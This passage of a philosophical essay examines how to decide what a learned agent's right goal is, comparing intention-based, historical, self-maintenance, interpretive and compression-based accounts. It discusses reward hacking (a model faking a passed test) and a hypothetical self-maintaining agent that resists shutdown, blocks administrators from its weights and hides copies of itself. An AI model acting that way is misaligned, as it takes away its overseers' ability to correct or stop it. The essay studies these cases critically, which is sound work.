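The standard definition of an artefact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, is an object that somebody made intentionally for some purpose. An artefact's function is what its makers or users intend it for. Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023) describes author-intention accounts, on which an artefact is whatever its original authors (its designers, inventors or builders) meant it to be. Other philosophers appeal to the intentions of users. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists both views beside two that rely less directly on anyone's intentions. One explains function by what a thing contributes to a larger system, as a spam filter contributes to managing email, and the other by the thing's history of selection and use.

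These views disagree about the function of a mustard jar that has held pencils for twenty years. Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that the usual view, that function depends on the maker's intentions, is fatally flawed. Artiga (2021) argues in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that function depends on both intention and reproduction. This theory fits chairs well, since carpenters copy designs that people like to sit on, but its implications are less clear when training has reproduced something that nobody intended.

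An intention theory must also allow for defective artefacts. *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (Juvshik 2021) defends the principle that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make one. Success here must be compatible with working badly, because a clock that loses an hour a day is still a clock, unlike a lump of brass that somebody hoped to turn into one. The coin agent is more like the slow clock, because it reaches the coin on ordinary levels.

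Users' intentions can also explain how a chance duplicate of a trained network has a function. An engineer who finds such a duplicate on a disk and uses it to collect coins has given it that function, even though it was never trained. Copied weights and networks that learned by imitating another network can get their functions in the same way.

### Parts that nobody planned

A clockmaker knows what each spring is for because she put it there to do something. The people who trained the coin agent wanted a result, but an algorithm produced the parts that achieve it. They may not know that a certain group of connections responds to the edges of pits, or even that the group exists.

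Hurshman argued in *Synthese* in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks lack functions that come from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, the argument is that such functions require engineers to have beliefs about how the components work, and engineers don't have those beliefs. The argument applies only to components, so one can accept it and still say that the coin agent as a whole is for getting coins.

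In response, the abstract defines "deployment functions" in two steps. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, for example, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. A component of the system then has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F, whether or not anyone has beliefs about the component.

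The example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. By the same reasoning, the coin agent's pit detector has the function of detecting pits, because detecting them helps the agent reach the coin.

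A defender of Hurshman could say that the example establishes less than this. Given the Romans' intentions, the harbour wall fails if it crumbles. It is harder to believe that a single grain of mineral malfunctions if it forms no plates, since it may merely have played no part in the wall's success. Wright's account of function had difficulty with broken things, and the same difficulty arises here. If a component has a function only because it contributes to what the system is for, a component that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. The abstract refers to components that fail to make their "characteristic" contribution, which helps when a part usually works. The coin agent's rightward drive helps it get the coin on most levels, so the drive can malfunction on the others. But a part that never worked has no characteristic contribution, and most large networks are one of a kind,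 so there is no healthy copy to compare it with.

Only the first step is strictly necessary to determine what a learned agent is supposed to pursue. Here the function of the whole agent comes first, because people's intentions are usually about the whole agent, whereas theories that start from the parts have to work up to it.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

The abstract sets three desiderata for a theory of function that is to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent:

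1. It should be normative, so that a part which fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning and has not simply taken on a different role.
2. It should allow a state to misrepresent something.
3. It should be relevant to the explanations that researchers want.

Selected-effects functions, which depend on training history, also meet the first two conditions, so the case for deployment functions rests on the third. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, say what a state represents in order to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They mostly want to know how a component helps with the tasks people now use the model for. The role it acquired in training may be quite different.

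This is a fair description of much of that research, but the list also includes prediction, which often requires knowing the training history. Suppose a company deploys a model to write working software and the model fakes a passed test. The model's deployment function explains why this counts as a failure, but an engineer who wants to predict when it will happen again would do better to find out which tricks were rewarded in training. Each notion of function is useful for some questions, and the third desideratum favours deployment functions only if one has already chosen to ask about present use.

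An explanation can also be useful without setting a standard for the things it describes. Farmers find it useful to divide plants into crops and weeds, and the division explains much of what farmers do, but a dandelion in a wheat field is not a defective plant. A natural reply is that people make AI systems for their own purposes, whereas nobody made the dandelion. That seems right, and the abstract mentions it too. But then the fact that the system is an artefact supports the standard, and the usefulness of the explanation adds little.

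### Goals that people set

A system's function can also differ from the goal it is supposed to pursue. A spam filter, like AlexNet, has a function but no goal. A company may deploy a chatbot to make money but want it to pursue only accurate answers, perhaps because a chatbot that tried to make money would put customers off. Deriving the right goal from a function therefore requires asking what people wanted the agent to pursue, as well as what they wanted to get from it.

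Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of a program that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. Judged only as a measurement, this is a bias, but it makes sense given that the designers wanted vulnerable people to seek help. Popa adopts a minimal account of agency, in which an agent is distinguishable from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to some goal or norm. An animal's goal can be survival or reproduction, but Popa argues that an AI system's goal comes from the problem that people are trying to solve. This would be true even of artificial life forms that could reproduce, since scientists might have built them that way only because it was cheaper than making each generation afresh. Any goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve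 the ones set through its design.

Popa's main concern is responsibility, and tracing a program's goals back to its designers helps show who should answer for its failures. But the claim about sub-goals doesn't accurately describe the coin agent, because running right on a level with a misplaced coin serves no goal that anybody set. The claim works better as a standard for judging the goals a system acquires, which are right if they serve what people wanted from the system and wrong otherwise.

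Fourie (2025), *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on an older version of this idea. For Aristotle, an oak has its ends within itself, while a bed has an end only because people make it and sleep in it. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. An end makes certain means necessary, as a saw needs hard teeth to cut. Fourie uses this to explain why capable systems might try to gain resources or avoid being switched off, and recommends managing such tendencies as features of these systems rather than as failures that engineers could eliminate. Other tendencies arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the circumstances of deployment combine in ways that the imposed end doesn't require.

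The coin agent moves from the first group to the second. On the training levels, an agent had to go right to get the coin. Once the coin is somewhere else, going right is an accident of how the training levels were built.

However, imposed ends can serve as a standard only if somebody meant to impose them. Training imposed the habit of running right only in the sense that it caused the habit, much as a carpenter's poor joints may cause a bed to wobble without making wobbling the bed's purpose. A tendency can also be a failure even when some end requires it. People who give a machine a task usually want to be able to switch it off as well, and if it resists, it has failed them in that respect, even if resisting helped with the task.

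### When the people disagree

Fourie points out that AI systems have several layers, including the hardware, the trained model, the service a business offers and the institution around it, and that people can impose conflicting ends at different layers. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer accurately, a furniture shop deploys it to sell sofas, and a customer uses it to find out whether a certain sofa will withstand her cat's scratching, which it won't. The definition of a deployment function mentions people who design, deploy *or* use a system, so the model has all three functions. It will fail at least one of them whether it answers accurately or praises the sofa.

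Now suppose the next customer wants the model to write letters that trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. He is using the model, or trying to, so on a literal reading it acquires the function of defrauding pensioners and malfunctions if it refuses. *Question 6*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), calls alignment with users' intentions a double-edged sword for this reason, and adds that people's values can be abhorrent too.

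The designer's intentions could determine what an artefact is for, so that a hammer is for driving nails even when someone uses it as a weapon. By this standard, however, a model built to defraud pensioners would be defective if it became unwilling to do so. The designer's plans can also become outdated. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reports a similar discussion about law, which some philosophers regard as an artefact with many authors. It quotes Ehrenberg, who says that we generally expect a creator's intention to give an artefact its function, but is unsure whether the relevant creator is that of the genre, the prototype or each single item. Since functions change, he would give more weight to how people use the law now than to how they first used it. Similarly, if most of a shop's visitors came to use its chatbot for homework, the chatbot would gradually become a homework helper,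 even if the shop objected.

Another possibility is to disregard wicked intentions, as most people would want a real system to do. But the fraudster's intention is as definite as anyone else's, so excluding it for being wicked means using a moral standard to decide which intentions count.

The best answer is probably the most modest one, that intentions supply the content of the standard only after something else has determined whose intentions count. A lock that keeps a burglar out isn't defective, although it frustrates his plans, because the lock belongs to the householder and the burglar has no say in what it is for. A similar rule could exclude the fraudster from deciding what the chatbot is for, and could settle whether the shop or the developer takes priority. The rule comes from ownership, contracts, law and custom rather than from the intentions themselves.

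### Writing the intentions down

AI companies have begun to publish what they want from their models. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI has a Model Spec, and we can naturally read these documents as statements of intended function. Outsiders can check a model's behaviour against a written specification, which they can't do with an intention in somebody's head. A large company whose employees want different things can also use the specification to state which of those wishes are official, and whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. The furniture shop's chatbot needs a rule of this second kind.

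A specification is both a rule and evidence of what its writers intended, and sometimes the rule differs from the intention. If a specification left out a "not" and so instructed the model to reveal customers' passwords, almost everyone would say that the model should keep them secret. A specification can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a company revises its specification in June and keeps offering a model that it trained in March. If deployment sets the standard, a habit that was correct in May may be a fault in July. This is odd but not absurd, since a bus driver's route can also change overnight.

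No specification can anticipate every case, so each one leaves a good deal to judgement. Fourie mentions the common formula that a system should be helpful, honest and harmless. Someone who asks how many painkillers it is safe to take may be careful or in danger, and the formula doesn't specify how likely the danger has to be before the model should answer differently. A longer document can give examples and an order of priority, but it will still use words such as "harm" or "reasonable", and the model will have to decide whether they apply to cases the examples don't cover. If the model decides badly, it has failed by the specification only on some reading of it, and nobody can list all the correct readings in advance.

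### Intentions that are unformed or mistaken

People's intentions may be no more definite than what they write. The verdict on the agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line depended on what its trainers had meant it to collect, but trainers may not have decided this. Someone who trains a robot to fetch the yellow ball may never have considered whether she cares about the colour or the shape. We can consider what she would say if asked, but her answer may depend on how the question is phrased.

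She may also want the wrong thing. Companies typically set the programs that choose what people see on social media to maximise clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that these programs will learn to manipulate users into becoming more predictable clickers. Such a program does well by the company's stated objective but fails to provide what users, and perhaps the company on reflection, want from the service.

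Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, should start out uncertain what they are, and should treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. Russell reports a result about off switches that shows why the uncertainty matters. Let $U$ be the value of some action to a person, positive if she would want it and negative if she wouldn't. The machine can act, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or do nothing, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let her stop it. If she knows what she wants, she will stop it exactly when $U$ is negative, and

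$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

Letting her decide is therefore never worse than the alternatives. For example, if the machine assigns a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting her decide is worth 6.

The result depends on her judgement. If she recognises what is good for her only with probability $q$, letting her decide is worth

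$$0.6 \times 10q - 0.4 \times 10(1 - q) = 10q - 4.$$

This is 5 at $q = 0.9$, still better than acting at once, but only 1 at $q = 0.5$, which is worse. Below 0.6, the machine serves her interests better by ignoring her. So a machine that underestimates her judgement will override her when it shouldn't, and observing her more won't correct this if its assumptions about how her behaviour reveals her preferences are wrong and fixed.

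Russell mentions versions of the model that allow for people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences. He lists evil preferences and preferences that change over time as open problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that representing values by a single number ignores the possibility that some of them can't be measured on a common scale. For example, if someone chooses to care for her father instead of taking a job abroad, there may still be no fact about whether she valued caring for him more, or by how much.

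### Feedback as evidence at every level

In his 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes building into the learner the assumption that the reward function, the specification and the users' reactions can all misrepresent what the agent should do. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people express with the word "should". He describes norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people, which need not amount to maximising any set of values. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, present its target as different from both learning people's values and imitating their behaviour.

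Learning a language is a rough example of what he has in mind. A child learns from adults who all make slips, leave sentences unfinished and occasionally correct her when she was right. Yet she learns to tell that some of what she heard was wrong, including some of the corrections.

Demski assumes that no loss function is perfect and that all of them are subject to Goodhart's law, by which any measure becomes a worse guide once something optimises for it. Adding a second function to judge the first doesn't help if the second can't be criticised. Cappelen and Dever's loan program had this problem with its highest scoring rule. Demski's proposal has no highest rule, so people can give feedback on an action, on how the learner evaluates actions, on how it learns to evaluate them, and so on. Since nobody can give feedback on infinitely many levels, what the learner picks up at one level has to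 inform the others. It must also learn how to interpret feedback, because feedback is imperfect too.

In the faulty levels, which gave a point for jumping into a corner and nothing for the coin, Demski's learner would treat the points only as evidence that jumping there is correct. A programmer's remark that the corners are a bug would count against that evidence. The remark would carry less weight if the programmer turned out to be careless about which levels had bugs. The proposal therefore allows for the reward signal being wrong, which is hard to do under a standard based purely on training history.

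It doesn't make the evidence decisive. Any finite set of remarks and corrections fits many standards, just as the training levels fitted both the coin and the right-hand end, so the learner's conclusions will depend on its initial assumptions. It is also unclear what the evidence is evidence of. If the correct standard is whatever people's negotiations would eventually settle on, it may depend on who takes part and what they discuss first. If it is something that everyone could get wrong forever, Demski's agenda gives a way to look for it without explaining what it is. This is less damaging to a plan for building machines than it would be to a theory of norms, since children learned to speak correctly long before anyone had a theory of correct speech.

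### Whose coin agent is it?

Suppose a company wants coins and trains the agent by rewarding it for touching them. By the company's intentions, the agent is supposed to go for the coin, so it is pursuing the wrong goal when it runs past one on a ledge. The company's intentions give a clearer answer than the agent's training history does, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the coin's position varied in training or on which cause in a chain one selects. The company already intended the agent to go for coins in unusual places, or would have if anyone had thought of them.

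The actual agent had no such company behind it, and Kokotajlo's remark about the cheese experiment suggests that its developers may have hoped it would miss the coin. This needn't reverse the verdict. A teacher who puts a trick question in an exam may hope that some pupils will fall for it, but their answer is still wrong, and her plan depends on its being wrong. Similarly, the experiment demonstrates a misgeneralised goal only if getting the coin was the agent's task. The experimenters set that task when they chose the reward, even if they had no use for the coins.

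Later users can give the agent a different function. A museum might install it in an exhibition about machine learning, where its job is to run past the coin while visitors watch. If someone then retrained it to collect coins, the curator could reasonably report that the exhibit was broken. The company and the curator would both be right about what their agent was supposed to do, even if the two agents had identical weights. An engineer who knows whom she works for can decide what to repair, but she couldn't tell from the network alone.

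## Standards based on the system as it is now

A doctor can usually tell that a heart is failing by looking at what it is doing for the patient, without knowing how hearts evolved. If something similar worked for learned agents, an engineer could find out what the coin agent is supposed to pursue by examining it as it runs today, regardless of how it was trained or who owns it. One account that might allow this bases the standard on the way some systems keep themselves going. On another, a system's goal is whatever goal best describes what it does.

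### What keeps a flame burning

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait can have a function even if it no longer does anything for the animal. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that we would then learn nothing about how an organism works now from the functions of its traits, and they propose an alternative based on self-maintenance. A simple example is a candle flame, which keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. The burning therefore maintains the conditions it needs to continue, a circular dependence that Mossio and colleagues call organisational closure. They argue that this closure explains why the burning is there, since it would stop without its own effects. It also sets a norm, since a self-maintaining system must act in certain ways or cease to exist.

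They don't think that the parts of a flame have functions, because everything in a flame combines to produce a single pattern and no part makes a contribution of its own. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentration, while DNA provides the template for proteins that constantly decay and need replacing. On their definition, a trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

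1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three. Oxygen helps keep an animal alive, but the animal doesn't make oxygen, so it is useful to the animal without having a function in it.

A heart that doesn't pump contributes nothing, so a theory based on current contributions needs a way to count it as broken. Mossio and colleagues therefore define functions relative to a class of systems and the ways its members can keep themselves going. If someone has been finding food and getting about by sight and her eyes stop working, they are dysfunctional, even though she can learn to manage without them. On this account, whether a part is dysfunctional doesn't depend on ancestors. A chance duplicate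 such as Swampman has a heart with the function of pumping from the moment he appears, because pumping keeps him alive.

### An agent that pays for its own servers

The coin agent doesn't meet the conditions. Neither touching coins nor running right keeps it in existence, because its weights are stored in a file that lasts equally well whether the agent plays well, badly or not at all. A training algorithm produced its parts, and people outside it pay for the electricity and replace broken disks. During training, running right brought reward, and reward strengthened the habit of running right. This was a kind of loop, but it went through the training program and ended when training did. On the organisational account, therefore, the finished agent has no right goal, and it makes no mistake when it runs past the coin.

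Most present AI systems fail for the same reasons, at least when considered alone. But one could consider them as parts of a larger system. Mossio and colleagues do this for reproductive organs, which don't help to maintain the animal that has them. They suggest that these organs have functions in a larger system, such as a lineage, though they concede that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. A company might also be such a system. It pays engineers to produce and maintain a chatbot, the chatbot earns money that keeps the company going, and the legal department contributes in a different way. By the three conditions, the chatbot then has the function of earning money. If it earns most by keeping lonely people talking late into the night, this standard counts it as dysfunctional when it sends them to bed.

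An agent might also come to meet the conditions by itself. Suppose one sells translations online, rents servers with the proceeds, makes backup copies of its weights and retrains any component that gets worse. Its translating helps to keep it running, its organisation maintains the components that translate, and selling, copying and repairing contribute in different ways. Depending on power stations and chip factories wouldn't rule it out, since animals depend on oxygen and food they didn't make. A stronger objection is that the agent needs its activity to keep running but not to exist. Its file would survive a long power cut undamaged, while an animal that stops working falls apart. But some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, and their parts still have functions. So such an agent would probably meet the conditions, at least roughly.

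On this account, some alarming behaviour would then count as correct. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. In an agent that maintained itself, blocking access could be a function, just as keeping poisons out is a function of a membrane. Hiding copies on other people's computers could be one too, and a component that let the administrators switch the agent off would be dysfunctional. If the agent's makers had built it to fetch coins, fetching coins would be correct only while it helped to pay for the servers. Once translation paid better, the agent could ignore every coin without malfunctioning.

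One possible reply is that an agent that shut down on request might help to maintain a society it belonged to, much as an animal's damaged cells often destroy themselves and so help to keep the animal alive. But this function would then conflict with the functions the agent has in maintaining itself. Mossio and colleagues call a function primary if it belongs to the more basic form of self-maintenance, so a nose is primarily for warming and moistening air and only secondarily for holding up spectacles. On that ranking, the agent's own survival would presumably come first.

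Keeping oneself going is also a doubtful standard for goals, even in living things. A firefighter who dies saving a child hasn't malfunctioned. This counts against using the account to decide what a whole agent should pursue. Mossio and colleagues offer it as a theory of hearts and membranes, and the example is no objection to that use.

### Whether an AI has a good of its own

Some philosophers think that things can go well or badly for an organism in its own right, but not for a machine. If things could go well or badly for a learned agent in this way, its right goals might be the ones that were good for it. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that present AI agents have no such good. Because friendship requires caring about a friend's good for the friend's own sake, they conclude that nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be a friend to one.

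Lott and Hasselberger compare a car with a camel. Both have parts with functions, and both can be in good or bad condition, since sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel. But one cannot understand a car's parts without knowing what the whole car is for, which is determined by human purposes. A vet can understand a camel's heart and legs without knowing what people use camels for, because those parts serve the camel's own life. Lott and Hasselberger think a chatbot is like the car in this respect.

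Lott and Hasselberger argue that the character a chatbot presents is a tool, as the software is. They are answering the obvious objection that people befriend the character and not the software. Their example is an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which speaks as someone in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program, because the character's misery serves the makers' purpose.

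This is persuasive for existing chatbots, but something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. People breed dogs to be gentle companions, and Lott and Hasselberger accept that dogs are not mere tools, because they are living beings. Whether something has a good of its own must therefore depend on how it is organised now. An agent that maintained its own servers might have some of the relevant organisation, though Lott and Hasselberger limit their claim to existing systems. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that artefacts get their functions from agents' goals, so philosophers cannot explain organisms' purposes by comparing organisms to machines. That supports the contrast between the car and the camel, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is itself an agent.

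Work in environmental ethics also challenges the contrast. Acid seems bad for a tree even though a tree wants nothing. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi examines the common explanation that trees have interests because their parts work towards ends, such as drawing up water. But a chef's knife also has parts with functions, such as a curved blade for rocking back and forth, so this explanation seems to imply that knives have interests. Defenders usually reply that a knife, unlike a tree, gets its functions from us. John Basl and Ronald Sandler respond with the example of synthetic organisms. A bacterium that engineers design to produce a drug is as much a product of human purposes as a knife is, yet acid is presumably as bad for it as for any other bacterium.

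In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls the belief that organisms have goods of their own and artefacts do not a "central dogma" of environmental ethics. Moosavi reports that, rather than conclude that trees have no interests, Basl accepts that artefacts have interests too. Many others think this consequence refutes any theory that implies it. Moosavi thinks the problem arises for theories that reduce functions to something else, such as a history of selection, and that a theory that doesn't do this can avoid the problem, though it has limitations of its own.

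Moosavi attributes to Basl the view that something is good for an organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and that those ends are what selection favoured in its ancestors. If training counts as selection, then coins are good for the coin agent, and the agent harms its own interests when it runs past one. The resulting standard for the agent's goals would be the standard of training history again, with the same uncertainty about whether training favoured the coin or the reward signal. It is also hard to believe that a small network is worse off when it misses a coin.

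### Goals as interpretations

An engineer who ignores the coin agent's survival and interests can still watch what it does. According to interpretationism, to have a goal is to be a system whose behavior the goal helps explain and predict. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, points out that you could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits or studying its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out the best move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He thinks that if it works reliably, nothing more is needed for the computer to want to win.

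Dennett takes the same relaxed view of functions. In one of his examples, a vending machine built to accept American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If someone ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for those coins, accepting one is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. He thinks there is no deeper fact about what the machine's internal state is for, and that the same is true of brains.

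David Lewis put more constraints on interpretation. In 1974 he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what that person believes and wants. The interpretation has to make the person's actions reasonable given those beliefs and desires. It also has to be charitable, which means the beliefs and desires should make sense given the person's life so far. Lewis later gave the example of a woman who takes care of her health. She might want a long life, or she might want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Her behaviour may fit both desires equally well, but charity rules out the second.

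Charity would also rule out a desire to touch the coin except on levels with a purple sky. It helps less in choosing between the coin and the wall, since nobody has much idea what a small network could sensibly want. It also makes wrong goals harder to find, because an interpreter who tries to ascribe only sensible desires is less likely to conclude that an agent has a goal it shouldn't have.

### Counting bits

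Compression offers a more exact way to compare interpretations. Take a record $x$ of what a system did, and look for the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Sometimes that program has the form

$$\text{find the } x \text{ that maximises } f(x), \text{ subject to certain constraints},$$

where $f$ is an objective. The system then counts as optimised for $f$, however it came to exist. Being easy to compress isn't enough. A crystal has a short description too, but the shortest one presumably gives the arrangement of its atoms and contains no objective.

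Suppose an agent crosses a maze in 100 steps, and at each step it can go up, down, left or right. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so listing the whole path takes 200. Suppose also that the map is already known and that the agent took the only shortest path to the end wall. If the program "take the shortest path to the wall" is 40 bits long, it saves 160 bits. In training, the coin is beside the wall, so "take the shortest path to the coin" does equally well.

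Moving the coin breaks the tie. If the coin is on a ledge, and the shortest path to it leaves the agent's actual path after 30 steps, the coin program gets only those 30 steps right. Correcting it takes about 7 bits to specify where it goes wrong and another 140 bits to list the remaining 70 moves.

| Description of the agent's path | Coin beside the wall | Coin on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| List of every move | 200 bits | 200 bits |
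| Shortest path to the wall | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Shortest path to the coin | 40 bits | about 187 bits |

The difference grows with more levels, because the objective has to be written only once. Listing the agent's moves on ten such levels would take 2,000 bits, while the wall program would still take 40.

These figures assume that there is only one shortest path. In an open field where the target is 60 squares to the right and 40 squares up, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ shortest paths, and it takes another 93 bits to specify which one the agent took. The saving falls from 160 bits to about 67. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* includes these extra bits in a general measure. It defines an agent's "telos" as roughly the number of bits saved by describing the agent's behaviour using the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. If the extra bits weren't counted,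 the best function would be one that gives every outcome a value of 0, since it is very short and every behaviour maximises it.

The measure also deals with an old objection to inferring goals from behaviour, that any behaviour maximises something, because one can always write a function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it did, even if it went round in circles. Such a function has to include a full description of the behaviour, so it is no shorter than that description. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* contrasts a machine that makes paperclips by any available means, which does extremely varied things for one simple end, with a pocket calculator, whose goal takes as long to describe as its behaviour.

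The number of bits in a description depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short word for coins and none for walls would favour the coin. But to reverse the result in the table, "wall" would have to take 147 more bits than "coin", and about ten times as many if the agent repeated its performance on ten levels. The choice of language therefore matters most in close cases. The method also has a more practical problem, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every record. Anyone who uses it has to compare the descriptions that people happen to think of.

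The result depends more on which facts about the agent one compresses. The shortest description of the coin agent's weights is probably a description of its training, including the network's layout, the level generator, the random starting point and the reward for reaching the coin. But a reward for reaching the wall would have produced exactly the same weights, and a description with that reward would be about as short. Moving the coin after training can't break this tie, because the weights stay the same. Compressing the weights therefore can't settle whether the goal is the coin or the wall, although compressing the behaviour gives the wall.

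### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Researchers who want to know whether AI systems have dangerous goals have tried to turn such ideas into measurements. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system on how well one can predict its decisions by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. A mouse in a maze scores lowest for cheese if it moves at random and highest if it always makes the one best move towards the cheese. A clumsy mouse would score low even if it badly wanted cheese. Everitt and colleagues therefore test a system's abilities separately, work out the best it could do with them, and see how close it comes to that when given a task.

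Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. They compare two ways of producing a policy $\pi_0$. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the ratio

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

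In Xu and Rivera's simplest experiments, the agent had four actions in each of ten states, which allows $4^{10}$, or about a million, policies. A policy that the random-reward method produced once in 10,000 attempts would score about 105. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate these scores from features of the policies. Under high-scoring policies, the agent tended to stay in place less often and keep more states within reach, as one would expect if it were pursuing a goal.

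They also tried the idea on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some versions on their errors at every word or part of a word in a text, and others on the error at just one, chosen at random. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, and it still worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. The difference is real, but it isn't clear that it has much to do with goals, since a model that gets feedback on one word in a hundred isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that gets feedback on all of them.

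Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure is objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their measure gives a score of 0 for any goal the system can't affect. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, and they describe cases where it is unclear whether the system can affect the goal. For example, if a black hole in the maze swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse can affect the goal depends on how one models its choices.

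Their more general objection is that it's unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the description can always be made more detailed. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. Langosco and colleagues made the wall in their experiment permeable and showed that their agent wasn't after the wall. But somebody has to think of each possibility before testing it. The measures also usually assume a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to consider whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

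To test whether goals can be found inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside agents, because the small networks sorted points into groups and, by Butlin's criteria, pursued no goals. Raw weights are also hard to read, since two networks can do the same thing with their weights in a different order. The researchers who found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT looked instead at the model's activity while it played.

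Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, and they would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. They may be right about what such a measure shows, but it doesn't follow that the results are arbitrary. An observer's interests affect the choice of candidate goals. Once someone has chosen the map, the language and the two candidates, the description lengths are fixed, and describing the agent's path takes 40 bits with the wall as the goal and about 187 with the coin.

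### Lapses and wrong goals

A best description allows an agent to fail. Suppose the agent in the maze is heading for the wall but occasionally makes a wrong move, then takes the shortest path from where it ends up. Recording when a wrong move happened and which of the three other moves the agent made takes about 8 bits, so five wrong moves reduce the saving from 160 bits to about 119. "Take the shortest path to the wall" is still by far the best description, and the wrong moves are failures to pursue the goal it ascribes. After about twenty wrong moves recorded this way, the saving would be gone, and so would the reason to ascribe the goal.

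The goal itself can't be wrong by this standard. An agent that runs past a coin on a ledge can be failing to do what it was supposed to do under the historical and intentional standards. Under the compression account, the same run is evidence that the coin was never its goal. The more consistently an agent pursues something its makers didn't want, the more bits that goal saves, and the stronger the grounds for ascribing it to the agent.

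An interpreter could keep the coin as the goal by also attributing to the agent a false belief that the coin is always on the right. This predicts the same path as the goal of reaching the wall but takes more bits, because she has to describe the belief as well as the goal. The extra bits would be justified only if the agent did something that the wall goal didn't predict, such as turning back on seeing a coin.

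She could also describe a larger system that includes the agent, such as the company that trains agents because it wants coins, checks how many they bring back, and retrains the ones that miss too many. The shortest description of this activity might well be that it is directed at getting coins. An agent's running past a coin would then be a lapse in the company's pursuit of coins. But this makes the agent a faulty instrument of the company's goal, and the standard it fails to meet is again what the company wants.

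## Standards based on rationality

People often criticise one another's goals without asking where those goals came from. If a man wants to lose weight and also eat a second dinner every night, his friends can point out that he can't have both, whoever taught him to want them. Many philosophers think rationality sets such standards for every agent. If they are right, a learned agent could have the wrong goal by a standard that doesn't depend on its training, its owners or whatever keeps it running.

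### What an inconsistent agent can lose

Coherence is the least demanding of these standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up 1 point to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 points, and a dealer offers it one swap at a time.

| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 point | C | 9 |
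| 2 | C and 1 point | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 point | A | 7 |

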